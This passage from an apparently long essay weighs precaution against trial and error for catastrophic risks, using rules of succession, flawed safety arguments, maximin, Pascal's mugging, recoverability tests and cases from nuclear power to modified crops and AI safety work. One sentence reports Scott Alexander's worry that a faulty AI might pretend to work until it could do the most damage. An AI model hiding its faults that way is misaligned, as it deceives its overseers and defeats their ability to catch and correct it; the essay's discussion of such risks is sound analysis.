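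A common alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that hasn't happened in n trials. If there have been 100 major inventions and none killed everyone, the chance that the next one will is about 1%. But we could only have observed a record without extinction, because extinction would have left no one to observe it. Alexander adds that the estimate depends on which past events are used for comparison. Past inventions suggest a risk near 0%, but by his count a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

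His own rule for complete ignorance also makes the answer depend on how scenarios are counted, which he criticises in others. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "AI will kill everyone", should give it a probability of 50%. But if the possibilities are that AI kills everyone, rules them or leaves them alone, equal ignorance gives each one 33%.

Alexander doesn't rely on this rule for his own estimate, which he bases on arguments about AI. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander has put the risk at between one in five and one in three without giving dates, which makes his estimate hard to compare with shorter-term forecasts. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks, a view that is compatible with Alexander's estimate.

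*Wizards and prophets of AI* lists views ranging from certain doom to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's estimate of under 2%, with Alexander's 33% in between. A policymaker who gave equal weight to estimates of 33%, 2% and 0.01% would get an average risk of about 12%, nearly all of it from the highest estimate. To bring the average below 1%, the policymaker would have to be at least 97% sure that the highest estimate was wrong. However, anyone can raise an average by adding an extreme estimate, so the weight given to each one needs a justification.

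From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to giving every conceivable disaster a probability of at least 1%, because the probability of some events in large systems falls almost to zero. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. From the New World also argues that earlier industrial revolutions levelled off long before anything like superintelligence, and expects AI to do the same. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, written in September 2026, replies that progress will no doubt level off some day, but that nobody has a good argument for any particular point. By then an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

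The coin example shows that very low probabilities can be reasonable, but the figure of one in a trillion assumes that the coins are fair and land independently. If there is a one in a million chance that the coins are two-headed, then the chance of 40 heads is also about one in a million. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

### When the safety calculation is wrong

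Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Such a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the report's figure. For a report that puts the risk at 10%, the same correction would make almost no difference.

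A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would need retracting if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

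The main test case came from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, critics feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same matter. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The argument relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but observers could exist only on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this gap after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

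*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the later Large Hadron Collider at CERN would cause a disaster. No one can be that confident that an argument contains no mistake. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument would have to be below 0.15%, even if only one in 10,000 such arguments were flawed. They thought that nobody had yet justified such a low figure.

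The weak point of this method is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A bridge may stand even if the proof that it will stand contains a mistake. The first example assumed a chance of 1 in 1,000, but if the true value were 1 in a billion, the corrected risk would be about the same as the reported one. The method is most useful for finding where the remaining danger lies. Measuring that danger requires some knowledge of how the world might behave if the experts were wrong.

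Nuclear weapons provide one case in which experts were wrong and another in which they were right. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos were among the best physicists in the world, and they knew that an error could kill people. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Much of the energy came from lithium-7, which they had treated as almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

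Twelve years earlier, Edward Teller had raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon worked out that it would not. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Teller and two colleagues explained that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so any reaction would die out.

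Castle Bravo's yield was 2.5 times what was expected. An error of that size would matter little to a calculation that found, with a safety factor of 1,000, that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but it could overturn one with a safety factor of 2. A decision-maker therefore needs to know the margin as well as the conclusion. A record of past successes can't replace the margin, because nobody would have survived to record a mistake about the atmosphere, whereas people survived the mistake about lithium-7 and Los Alamos learned from it.

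Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million, provided they don't share an assumption. The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider similarly argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense old stars would still rule out black holes that could quickly swallow the Earth.

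### Expected value, maximin and a premium against catastrophe

Even a careful estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a technology would bring a gain of 10 units, and a catastrophe would bring a loss of a million. Containment would reduce the value by 2 units and remove 99% of the danger. The table shows the expected value of each choice.

| Chance of catastrophe | Go ahead | Go ahead with containment | Refuse |
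|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 9.99 | 8.00 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 9.00 | 7.99 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −90 | 7.00 | 0 |

Someone who maximises expected value would choose containment only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 1 in 500,000. If all three chances in the table seemed equally likely, the average would be about 1 in 30,000, so containment would be the best choice. People therefore don't need to agree fully on the probability to make this decision.

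The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them. Here it means refusing in every row, even though containment would reduce a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10 billion. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that a follower of maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. The rule also can't be used to choose between the options if refusal could lead to catastrophe too, as Cowen believes, because every option then has the same worst outcome.

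The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a compromise called the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. Under it, regulators should count unlikely catastrophes at their full expected value and pay something extra to avoid them, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities, regulators may aim to rule out the worst outcome, as long as this doesn't cost too much. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, containment costs slightly more than twice the expected loss it prevents, so a regulator willing to pay that premium would choose it. Taleb and colleagues criticise Sunstein because his article against the precautionary principle doesn't separate local harm from global ruin. But his catastrophic harm principle does treat catastrophes separately, so the two positions are closer than Taleb and colleagues imply.

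Sunstein's principle doesn't fix the size of the premium. A government that spent 0.1% of national income guarding against each of 1,000 conceivable catastrophes would use up all of that income. A government applying the principle also needs a way to rule out fanciful dangers and to check whether the precautions could cause a catastrophe themselves.

Expected value has the opposite problem with far-fetched dangers, because a large enough stake can outweigh any doubt. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill 10^15 people by magic if the victim refuses. If the victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real, refusing leads to 1,000 expected deaths. If the victim still refuses, the stranger can threaten to kill 10^18 people instead, which raises the expected deaths to a million unless the threat also becomes less believable.

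A company could evade a rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, by dividing a dangerous programme into small steps. If each of 10,000 steps had a one in 2 million chance of disaster, the company could ignore every step, although together they would carry a risk of about 0.5%. A better answer is to assign a threat a probability that falls at least as fast as its claimed size grows. This is plausible for threats made by a stranger in the street, who can invent a large number as easily as a small one, but less plausible for physical dangers whose size follows from a known mechanism.

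Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that nobody can prove it safe to drop a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so disaster seems just as likely if you don't drop it, and the two risks cancel out. A new germ is different, because biologists can describe how it would spread, and leaving it in the freezer doesn't carry the same risk.

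*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts even Aaronson's upper limit of 2%. It doesn't answer people who defend probabilities close to zero. From the New World does compare the worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because of the infinite reward. The dispute with people who defend such low probabilities has to be about the estimate itself.

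A rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe is often enough. In the example of the thousand projects, screening out the strange ones lost 900 units a round. If the future is worth 9 million units, the screen is worthwhile whenever the chance of ruin is above 1 in 10,000 a round. A funder who is 90% sure that the strange projects are harmless, but fears a 1% chance of ruin a round if they aren't, faces an average risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the break-even level. The funder would have to be 99% sure they were harmless before dropping the screen. If a test could establish whether they were harmless without itself risking ruin, it would be worth up to 810 units a round, because there is a 90% chance it would show that the screen was unnecessary.

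## What makes a loss recoverable

A funder who screens out dangerous projects has to decide which failures would be ruinous and which would be recoverable. Under the argument for variance, almost all failures count as recoverable, because its fourth premise is that society can recover from failed trials.

### Learning from error

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky argued in a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), that safety comes from correcting mistakes over time. First models are rarely reliable, but a society that forbids them never gets the second generation, whose makers would have learned from the first models' faults. He quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who had argued in 1968 that waiting for all the facts before doing anything new is also an experiment, and no less risky than trying things out in the real world.

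In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky distinguish "anticipation", the attempt to prevent harm in advance, from "resilience", the capacity to learn from harm and bounce back. Resilience depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and energy, which help against dangers that nobody predicted. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Aaron Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety*, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, but a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed tens of thousands, by his count. Most estimates for Managua are lower, between 4,000 and 11,000, but still far above the toll of about 65 in Los Angeles. Wealth probably explains only part of the difference, since the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city.

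Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, found that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they expected. Soon after American farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and many of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the blossom had gone. But some errors left lasting damage. By the 1920s, some orchard soils held more than 40 times the natural level of arsenic, and young trees struggled to survive.

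Adam Thierer applies Wildavsky's argument to technology policy under the name "permissionless innovation". He told Jared Meyer that restrictions on human creativity should generally be a last resort. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) likewise argues against precaution as the default for AI, because precaution interrupts the learning curve by which companies improve their designs and cut costs.

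Thierer recommended Wildavsky's books to Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote technological progress. Crawford largely agreed with their approach, but replied that nobody can learn or recover from a mistake that ends everything. He said that worse risks require more analysis and planning beforehand.

Wildavsky had conceded much of this. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepted that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system, people would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". In his 1979 letter, he was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several energy sources can cope when one fails.

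Thierer also allows an exception, but a narrower one. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says there are stronger grounds for precaution when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If a danger must meet all five conditions, the exception excludes most of the cases that worry Crawford. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction isn't highly probable, and a harm that builds over decades isn't immediate.

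### When a loss is irreversible

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can't also spend it working. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it hardly calls for special precautions. The important considerations are what people have lost, how serious the loss is, and what it would cost to restore or replace it. A forest can often be regrown at some expense, but nobody can bring back a person killed by air pollution. Sunstein therefore suggests that losses lie on a continuum, from those that are cheap to reverse to those that no amount of money could reverse.

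Permanence can also matter because people expect to know more later. Suppose that clearing a forest would earn 20 units, and that a survey next year will show whether the standing forest is worth 0 or 30, with equal probability. Clearing it now brings an average net gain of 5, since the standing forest is worth 15 on average. If the owner waits a year, clearing earns 2 units less, but the owner can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 30, so the average net gain is 9. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open its option value. Sunstein warns that precautions can use up options too, since a government can't recover the money it has spent on a precaution.

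Some things also have no substitute. A person who mourns the extinction of tigers doesn't think money could make up for it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever people can do is not enough.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. As rough illustrations, a cup of coffee doesn't regain the heat it has lost to a cold room, a surgeon can't restore a destroyed optic nerve, and a company can't get back what it spent on advertising. Manson also asks whether calling a change irreversible only describes it or also partly evaluates it. Some irreversible changes, such as coffee cooling, harm nobody.

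Whether a loss counts as recoverable can also depend on the period considered. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 papers that relied on these concepts and found that 74.7% never defined them. Some researchers called a change irreversible if it would last longer than the period people care about, such as a century, while others kept the word for changes that nobody could ever undo, such as extinction.

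A loss is irreversible if nobody can restore what mattered, or provide an adequate substitute, within the period that concerns those who suffer it. Such a loss is still recoverable for society as a whole unless it permanently removes the ability to repair damage and correct mistakes. Sailors and the animals they brought to Mauritius wiped out the dodo in the 17th century, but people could learn from the mistake and protect other birds.

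Philosophers use a similar idea to define the worst disasters. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild, and a dystopia that nobody can escape, such as a permanent world regime that crushes every revolt.

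The number of deaths therefore doesn't determine whether a disaster is existential. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, perhaps as many as were alive 3,000 years ago, and their descendants might rebuild. A permanent tyranny could be existential even if it killed very few people. Nobody can observe whether a collapse or a regime will last for ever, so people have to judge whether the means of recovery have survived.

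### Four tests

Morone and Woodhouse list several conditions that make trial and error a poor way to control a technology. A trial may affect the whole globe, its effects may be irreversible, and the evidence may come too late. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. There may also be too many hazards to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States when they wrote. Their list suggests four questions to ask about any possible harm:

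1. Does it spread by itself?
2. Will people notice it before it is complete?
3. Can they withdraw its source?
4. Will people who are able to repair it remain?

Whether a loss is unrecoverable depends on the answer to the question about repair. The other three questions show how a harm might grow until nobody could repair it. To be "able" to repair a loss, survivors need knowledge, resources and the freedom to act. HIV spreads by itself, infected people for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981, and has no source that anyone can withdraw, and it has killed more than 40 million people. But there were still researchers who could develop treatments, and most patients who take them can now expect to live for decades.

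| Case | Spreads by itself? | Noticed in time? | Source withdrawn? | Able people remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | no | after four years | yes | yes |
| Leaded petrol | drifts, but doesn't multiply | decades late | yes, but lead stays in soil | yes |
| Ozone-depleting refrigerants | drift worldwide, but don't multiply | yes, narrowly | production only | yes |
| Chernobyl | drifts, but decays | within days | partly | yes |
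| Escaped engineered pathogen | yes, and multiplies | uncertain | often impossible | depends on the pathogen |

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with malformed limbs or other injuries. After doctors in Germany and Australia linked the injuries to the drug, the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. The children's injuries were permanent, but the harm couldn't spread to people who hadn't been exposed to the drug. Taleb and colleagues also treat it as a local harm, despite their low opinion of the experts who missed the danger. Doctors later learned to use thalidomide, under strict controls, to treat a bone marrow cancer and complications of leprosy.

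Leaded petrol did far more damage because people acted so late. Several workers died of lead poisoning at American plants in 1924, and doctors publicly warned of a wider danger the next year, but the United States didn't begin to phase lead out until the 1970s. Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that about half of the Americans then alive had been exposed to harmful levels as children. Cars stopped emitting lead as soon as drivers changed fuel, and the average level in Americans' blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, but exposed children cannot regain the intelligence they lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* identifies ignored warnings like these as one of the main motives for precaution.

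Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, came closer to a global disaster. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit production. Manufacturers could stop making the gases but couldn't remove those already in the air. CFC-11, one of the most common, lasts about 52 years on average, so half of any release remains after 36 years. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

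The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people from their homes. Later estimates of cancer deaths run into the thousands. But fallout weakens as it spreads and decays. Half of the caesium-137 decays every 30 years, so about 60% of the amount released is now gone. The society around the plant also survived well enough for workers to keep the other reactors running until 2000.

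An escaped pathogen could make thousands of copies of itself in every person it infected. The nearest real example may be an influenza strain that appeared in 1977 and closely resembled strains from about 1950. Many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world within a year, and its descendants kept infecting people until another strain displaced them in 2009. The 1977 strain was fairly mild, so enough people survived to respond to it. An engineered germ that was much more lethal and spread before causing symptoms could fail all four tests.

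### Modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues apply total precaution to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear power. By genetically modified they mean transgenic crops, which carry genes transferred from other organisms. The project page for *The Precautionary Principle* places these in a different class of risk from crops produced by conventional breeding or other modifications.

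According to Taleb and colleagues, scientists have studied the harm from radiation, meltdowns and nuclear waste extensively, and the harm from a local use of nuclear power stays well below global scale. Governments can therefore weigh its risks against its benefits. If countries used so much nuclear power that the harm might no longer be local, Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to it too. They are also concerned that waste remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

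Taleb and colleagues worry about genetically modified crops because the harm might spread without limit. The plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the genes. Farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas, and almost everyone eats the products. In 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues criticize regulators for assessing the added protein largely in isolation and neglecting its effects on the plant's chemistry and the surrounding farm. They argue that conventional breeders try small changes locally over many generations, so a harmful variety dies out before it reaches the whole food supply.

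They anticipate two common defences of genetically modified crops. The first is that genes also move between species in nature. They reply that the surviving transfers have passed a long process of selection. The second is that the crops will prevent famine. They reply that this is like urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, when better farm policies could feed them.

Genetic Literacy Project's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb warns of unpredictable dangers from GMOs* objects that most geneticists would dispute this description of their work. Conventional breeding is less gentle than the description suggests. Since the 1920s, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, releasing more than 3,000 varieties. The mistakes of conventional breeding don't always stay local, either. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of American maize because around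 85% of the crop had inherited the same weakness from conventional breeding. Growing the same plants everywhere was dangerous, as Taleb and colleagues would expect, but genetic engineering played no part. Seed companies returned to other hybrids, and the harvest recovered the next year.

Critics also ask how a gene for resisting weedkiller could destroy the biosphere. Taleb and colleagues say that analysts don't need to know the mechanism, because they can tell whether a risk is systemic from how the system is connected. This is the weakest step in their argument, because connections show how far a harm could spread, but they don't show that the harm exists or would be fatal. For example, a new brand of table salt would not threaten civilisation, even though almost everybody eats salt.

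The evidence since 2014 favours the critics on health. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from modified crops were less safe than foods from other crops. The review also compared North America, where people had eaten foods from modified crops since the 1990s, with western Europe, where people ate much less of them. Patterns of cancer, obesity and other conditions did not differ between the two regions in the way one would expect if the foods were harmful.

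Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale for about 30 years without a global disaster, which is stronger evidence against a large annual risk than a small one. If the chance of a disaster had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years would have been only 4%. At 1% a year, it would have been 74%, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence against a risk of that size. Taleb and colleagues make the same point by saying that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe.

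The evidence gives them more support on the spread of modified plants. Creeping bentgrass, a lawn grass that the company Scotts had modified to resist a weedkiller, escaped from trial plots in Oregon and Idaho, and workers have not been able to remove it all. Insects have also adapted to crops that produce their own insecticide. Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière reported in 2023 that cases of resistance serious enough to weaken these crops had risen from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. Sunstein mentions such resistance as a possible irreversible loss. So far, though, the escaped grass is a local nuisance, and farmers who face resistant insects can change their seeds or spray.

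### Why people misclassify technologies

The four tests give different answers for different modified crops. Maize can't survive for long without farmers, so a country could withdraw a harmful variety within a few seasons, unless its genes had entered local seed stocks or wild relatives. A grass with tiny seeds and wild relatives nearby is much harder to withdraw. A gene drive fails the test of spread because biologists design it to spread an altered gene through a wild population. Total precaution therefore seems too broad for modified crops as a group, although some need strict containment. "Nuclear power" is too broad a category for the same reason, and Taleb and colleagues recognise this by making their verdict depend on the quantity.

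Experts have made classification errors in both directions. When Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs in the late 1920s, the gases seemed exceptionally safe because they neither burned nor poisoned people, unlike the refrigerants they replaced. Nobody identified the threat to the ozone layer for more than 40 years. In the 1970s, many people feared that splicing genes between organisms would cause new epidemics. Morone and Woodhouse report that thousands of experiments had caused no known health problems by the late 1980s. Scientists had voluntarily paused some experiments while they worked out safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference, so their caution may have contributed to the good record.

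*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how regulators can easily change a technology early on, when they know little about its effects, but find it harder once they know more, because companies and customers have come to depend on it. This problem is less severe when scientists understand how the harm would come about, even if the technology itself is new. Biologists can predict that a transmissible germ they have never seen might spread, but to foresee the harm from CFCs, scientists would first have had to think of looking 20 kilometres above the ground.

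A first classification should therefore be provisional. It is more reliable when it concerns a particular use in a particular place and somebody can explain how the trial could lead to the harm. Crawford similarly thinks bans on research should be either narrow or temporary.

### Scale, speed and preparation

The harm from a technology can also go from recoverable to unrecoverable as its use grows. A few thousand refrigerators full of CFCs would have done no measurable harm to the ozone layer. A 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues found that if production had kept growing by 3% a year, two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Luck also mattered. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, noted in his 1995 lecture that industry might have chosen bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Bromine destroys ozone so much more effectively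 that a catastrophic hole could have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone knew what to look for.

A fast response matters most when a harm multiplies. If a factory poisons 100 people a week, closing it after 20 weeks instead of 10 doubles the number of victims. If an outbreak starts with one case and doubles every week, the same delay raises the number of cases from about 1,000 to about a million. A country with good disease surveillance may therefore recover easily from a germ that would overwhelm a country without it.

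Preparation can stop a harm from multiplying. If each patient infects three others on average, an outbreak grows until too few people are left to infect. If vaccines and isolation reduce that number to 0.9, one case leads to about ten in total. In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham infected and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Health officials quickly traced and vaccinated her contacts, and the only other person to catch the disease was her mother, who had a mild case. Nearly every country has since ended routine smallpox vaccination, so far more people would lack immunity if the virus escaped today.

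Cotton farmers in Arizona and India had different results with the same genetically modified crop. In Arizona, farmers also planted patches of ordinary cotton, where pink bollworms without resistance to the modified cotton could survive and breed with any resistant ones. They later combined the modified cotton with releases of sterile moths, and in 2018 the US government declared the insect eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. In India, few farmers planted such patches, and the bollworm became resistant.

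The general resources Wildavsky describes help with all of this, since a rich country can pay for laboratories, vaccines and spare seed. In *Searching for Safety*, he thinks resilience is usually the better strategy but agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Resilience needs working institutions to collect and share what people learn, and a large enough disaster could destroy them.

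## What too much caution costs, and whether those costs are permanent

A defender of variance can accept that ruin ends all further trials and still object that caution also risks extreme losses. A society that blocks a technology may lose lives the technology would have saved. Preventing small failures may let a larger one build up, and policing dangerous inventions may create a government that nobody can remove.

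### Nuclear power and the cost of delay

*Should GPT exist?* (Aaronson, 2023) uses nuclear power as its main example of harmful caution. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Aaronson argues that they overloaded the industry with bureaucracy and drove up its costs, so countries burned more fossil fuel and brought on today's climate crisis.

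In 2007 Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in The Lancet that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power caused about 0.07. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, delaying one reactor by ten years leads to about 2,000 more deaths if coal plants run in its place, or about 220 if gas plants do, at 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour.

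Death tolls for all fossil fuels overstate what reactors could have prevented. Freethought Blogs' *Yes, it's an argument for nuclear power* (2021) uses a figure of eight million deaths. This is close to the estimate by Vohra and colleagues that air pollution from fossil fuels killed 8.7 million people in 2018. Lelieveld and colleagues later put the annual toll at about 5.1 million. Both estimates include pollution from cars, factories and home heating, which reactors alone could not have eliminated. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power, mentions only tens of thousands of deaths a year, which is far too low for the whole world.

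Aaronson probably blames the activists for too much. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. He also admits that his story could change again if warming from fossil fuels turned out to be the only thing preventing an ice age.

Some losses from delay are permanent, such as deaths from air pollution. But a country that adopts a technology 20 years late can still catch up, sometimes quickly. France got about 8% of its electricity from nuclear power in 1974 and about 75% in 1990. Catching up is harder once the builders have lost their experience. Flamanville 3, the first reactor France had started in more than a decade, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget.

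Roughly a fifth of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, long after the delay ends. Removing it would be very expensive, but people could still try. On present evidence, restricting nuclear power was therefore a very large loss that society can recover from.

Alexander sees the same pattern in medical ethics boards that delay life-saving research and in planning rules that make housing scarce. He doesn't apply this argument to advanced AI, because a faulty reactor fails in predictable and limited ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work until it could do the most damage.

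### When small failures prevent large ones

Caution can also make the eventual disaster worse. Taleb and the political scientist Mark Blyth argued in Foreign Affairs in 2011 that systems whose managers suppress every disturbance look calm while hidden risks accumulate. Fire suppression is a common example. From 1935 the US Forest Service tried to put out every forest fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In the dry pine forests of the American West, frequent small fires had cleared away dead wood and young trees. Without those fires, this fuel piled up, and later fires burned hot enough to kill the old trees too.

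Suppose a forest gains 1 unit of fuel a year, and each fire burns all of it and does damage equal to the square of the fuel. A fire every five years does 25 units of damage, or 250 over 50 years. If firefighters prevent every fire for 50 years and then lose control of one, it does 2,500 units of damage. If damage were proportional to fuel, the total would be 50 units either way. Suppression therefore increases total damage when damage grows faster than fuel and the fuel stays in place until it burns. Controlled burning or thinning removes the fuel without waiting for an accident.

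The pattern doesn't hold for all forests. Fires burned about a third of Yellowstone National Park in 1988, but decades of firefighting there probably made little difference, because the park's high lodgepole pine forests had burned in huge fires every century or two long before anyone fought them.

Before 2008, debt built up in the banking system as dead wood builds up in a forest without fires. Banks judged risk partly from recent price movements, so the long calm made it seem safe to borrow more. By 2007, several large American investment banks held about $30 of assets for every $1 of their own capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets would wipe out that capital. With $10 of assets per $1, they could have survived a fall of almost 10%.

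But frequent small crises don't reliably prevent large ones. The United States had repeated banking panics between 1873 and 1907, and about 9,000 of its banks still failed between 1930 and 1933. After the government began insuring deposits in 1934, bank failures became rare, and no comparable crisis followed for decades. Anyone who claims that caution is building up the risk of a disaster should be able to identify and measure what is accumulating, such as dead wood or debt.

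### Whether safety work makes AI failures worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, apply a similar argument to AI. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend should refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. (They suggest one that kills at least 10,000 people.)
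2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work on AI. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

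Some critics may argue that safety can improve faster than danger grows. The counterargument is that safety depends on fallible people, and that preventing every disaster requires precision while causing one does not. Even if AI's power to protect kept pace with its power to harm on average, a brief imbalance could be catastrophic.

But a failure may not be inevitable if the dangerous period ends. Suppose AI grows more powerful for 20 years and then becomes safe. A failure would do 1 unit of damage in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on. The table shows what happens if safety work cuts the yearly chance of a first failure from 10% to 1%.

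| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of a failure within 20 years | Average damage if there is one | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 18% | 10.2 | 1.9 |

Safety work makes the first failure worse on average, as Cappelen and colleagues predict, but it also makes failure much less likely. If the dangerous period never ended, the expected damage would rise from 10 to 100 units, and their argument would succeed.

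Weak safety measures can do harm. Suppose that a failure in the first ten years is recoverable and teaches developers to prevent all later ones, while a first failure in the next ten years kills everyone. If the yearly chance of failure is 20%, the chance of extinction is about 10%, because a recoverable failure usually comes first. Cutting the yearly chance to 5% raises the chance of extinction to 24%. Cutting it to 1% lowers the chance of extinction to 9%, and further cuts keep lowering it.

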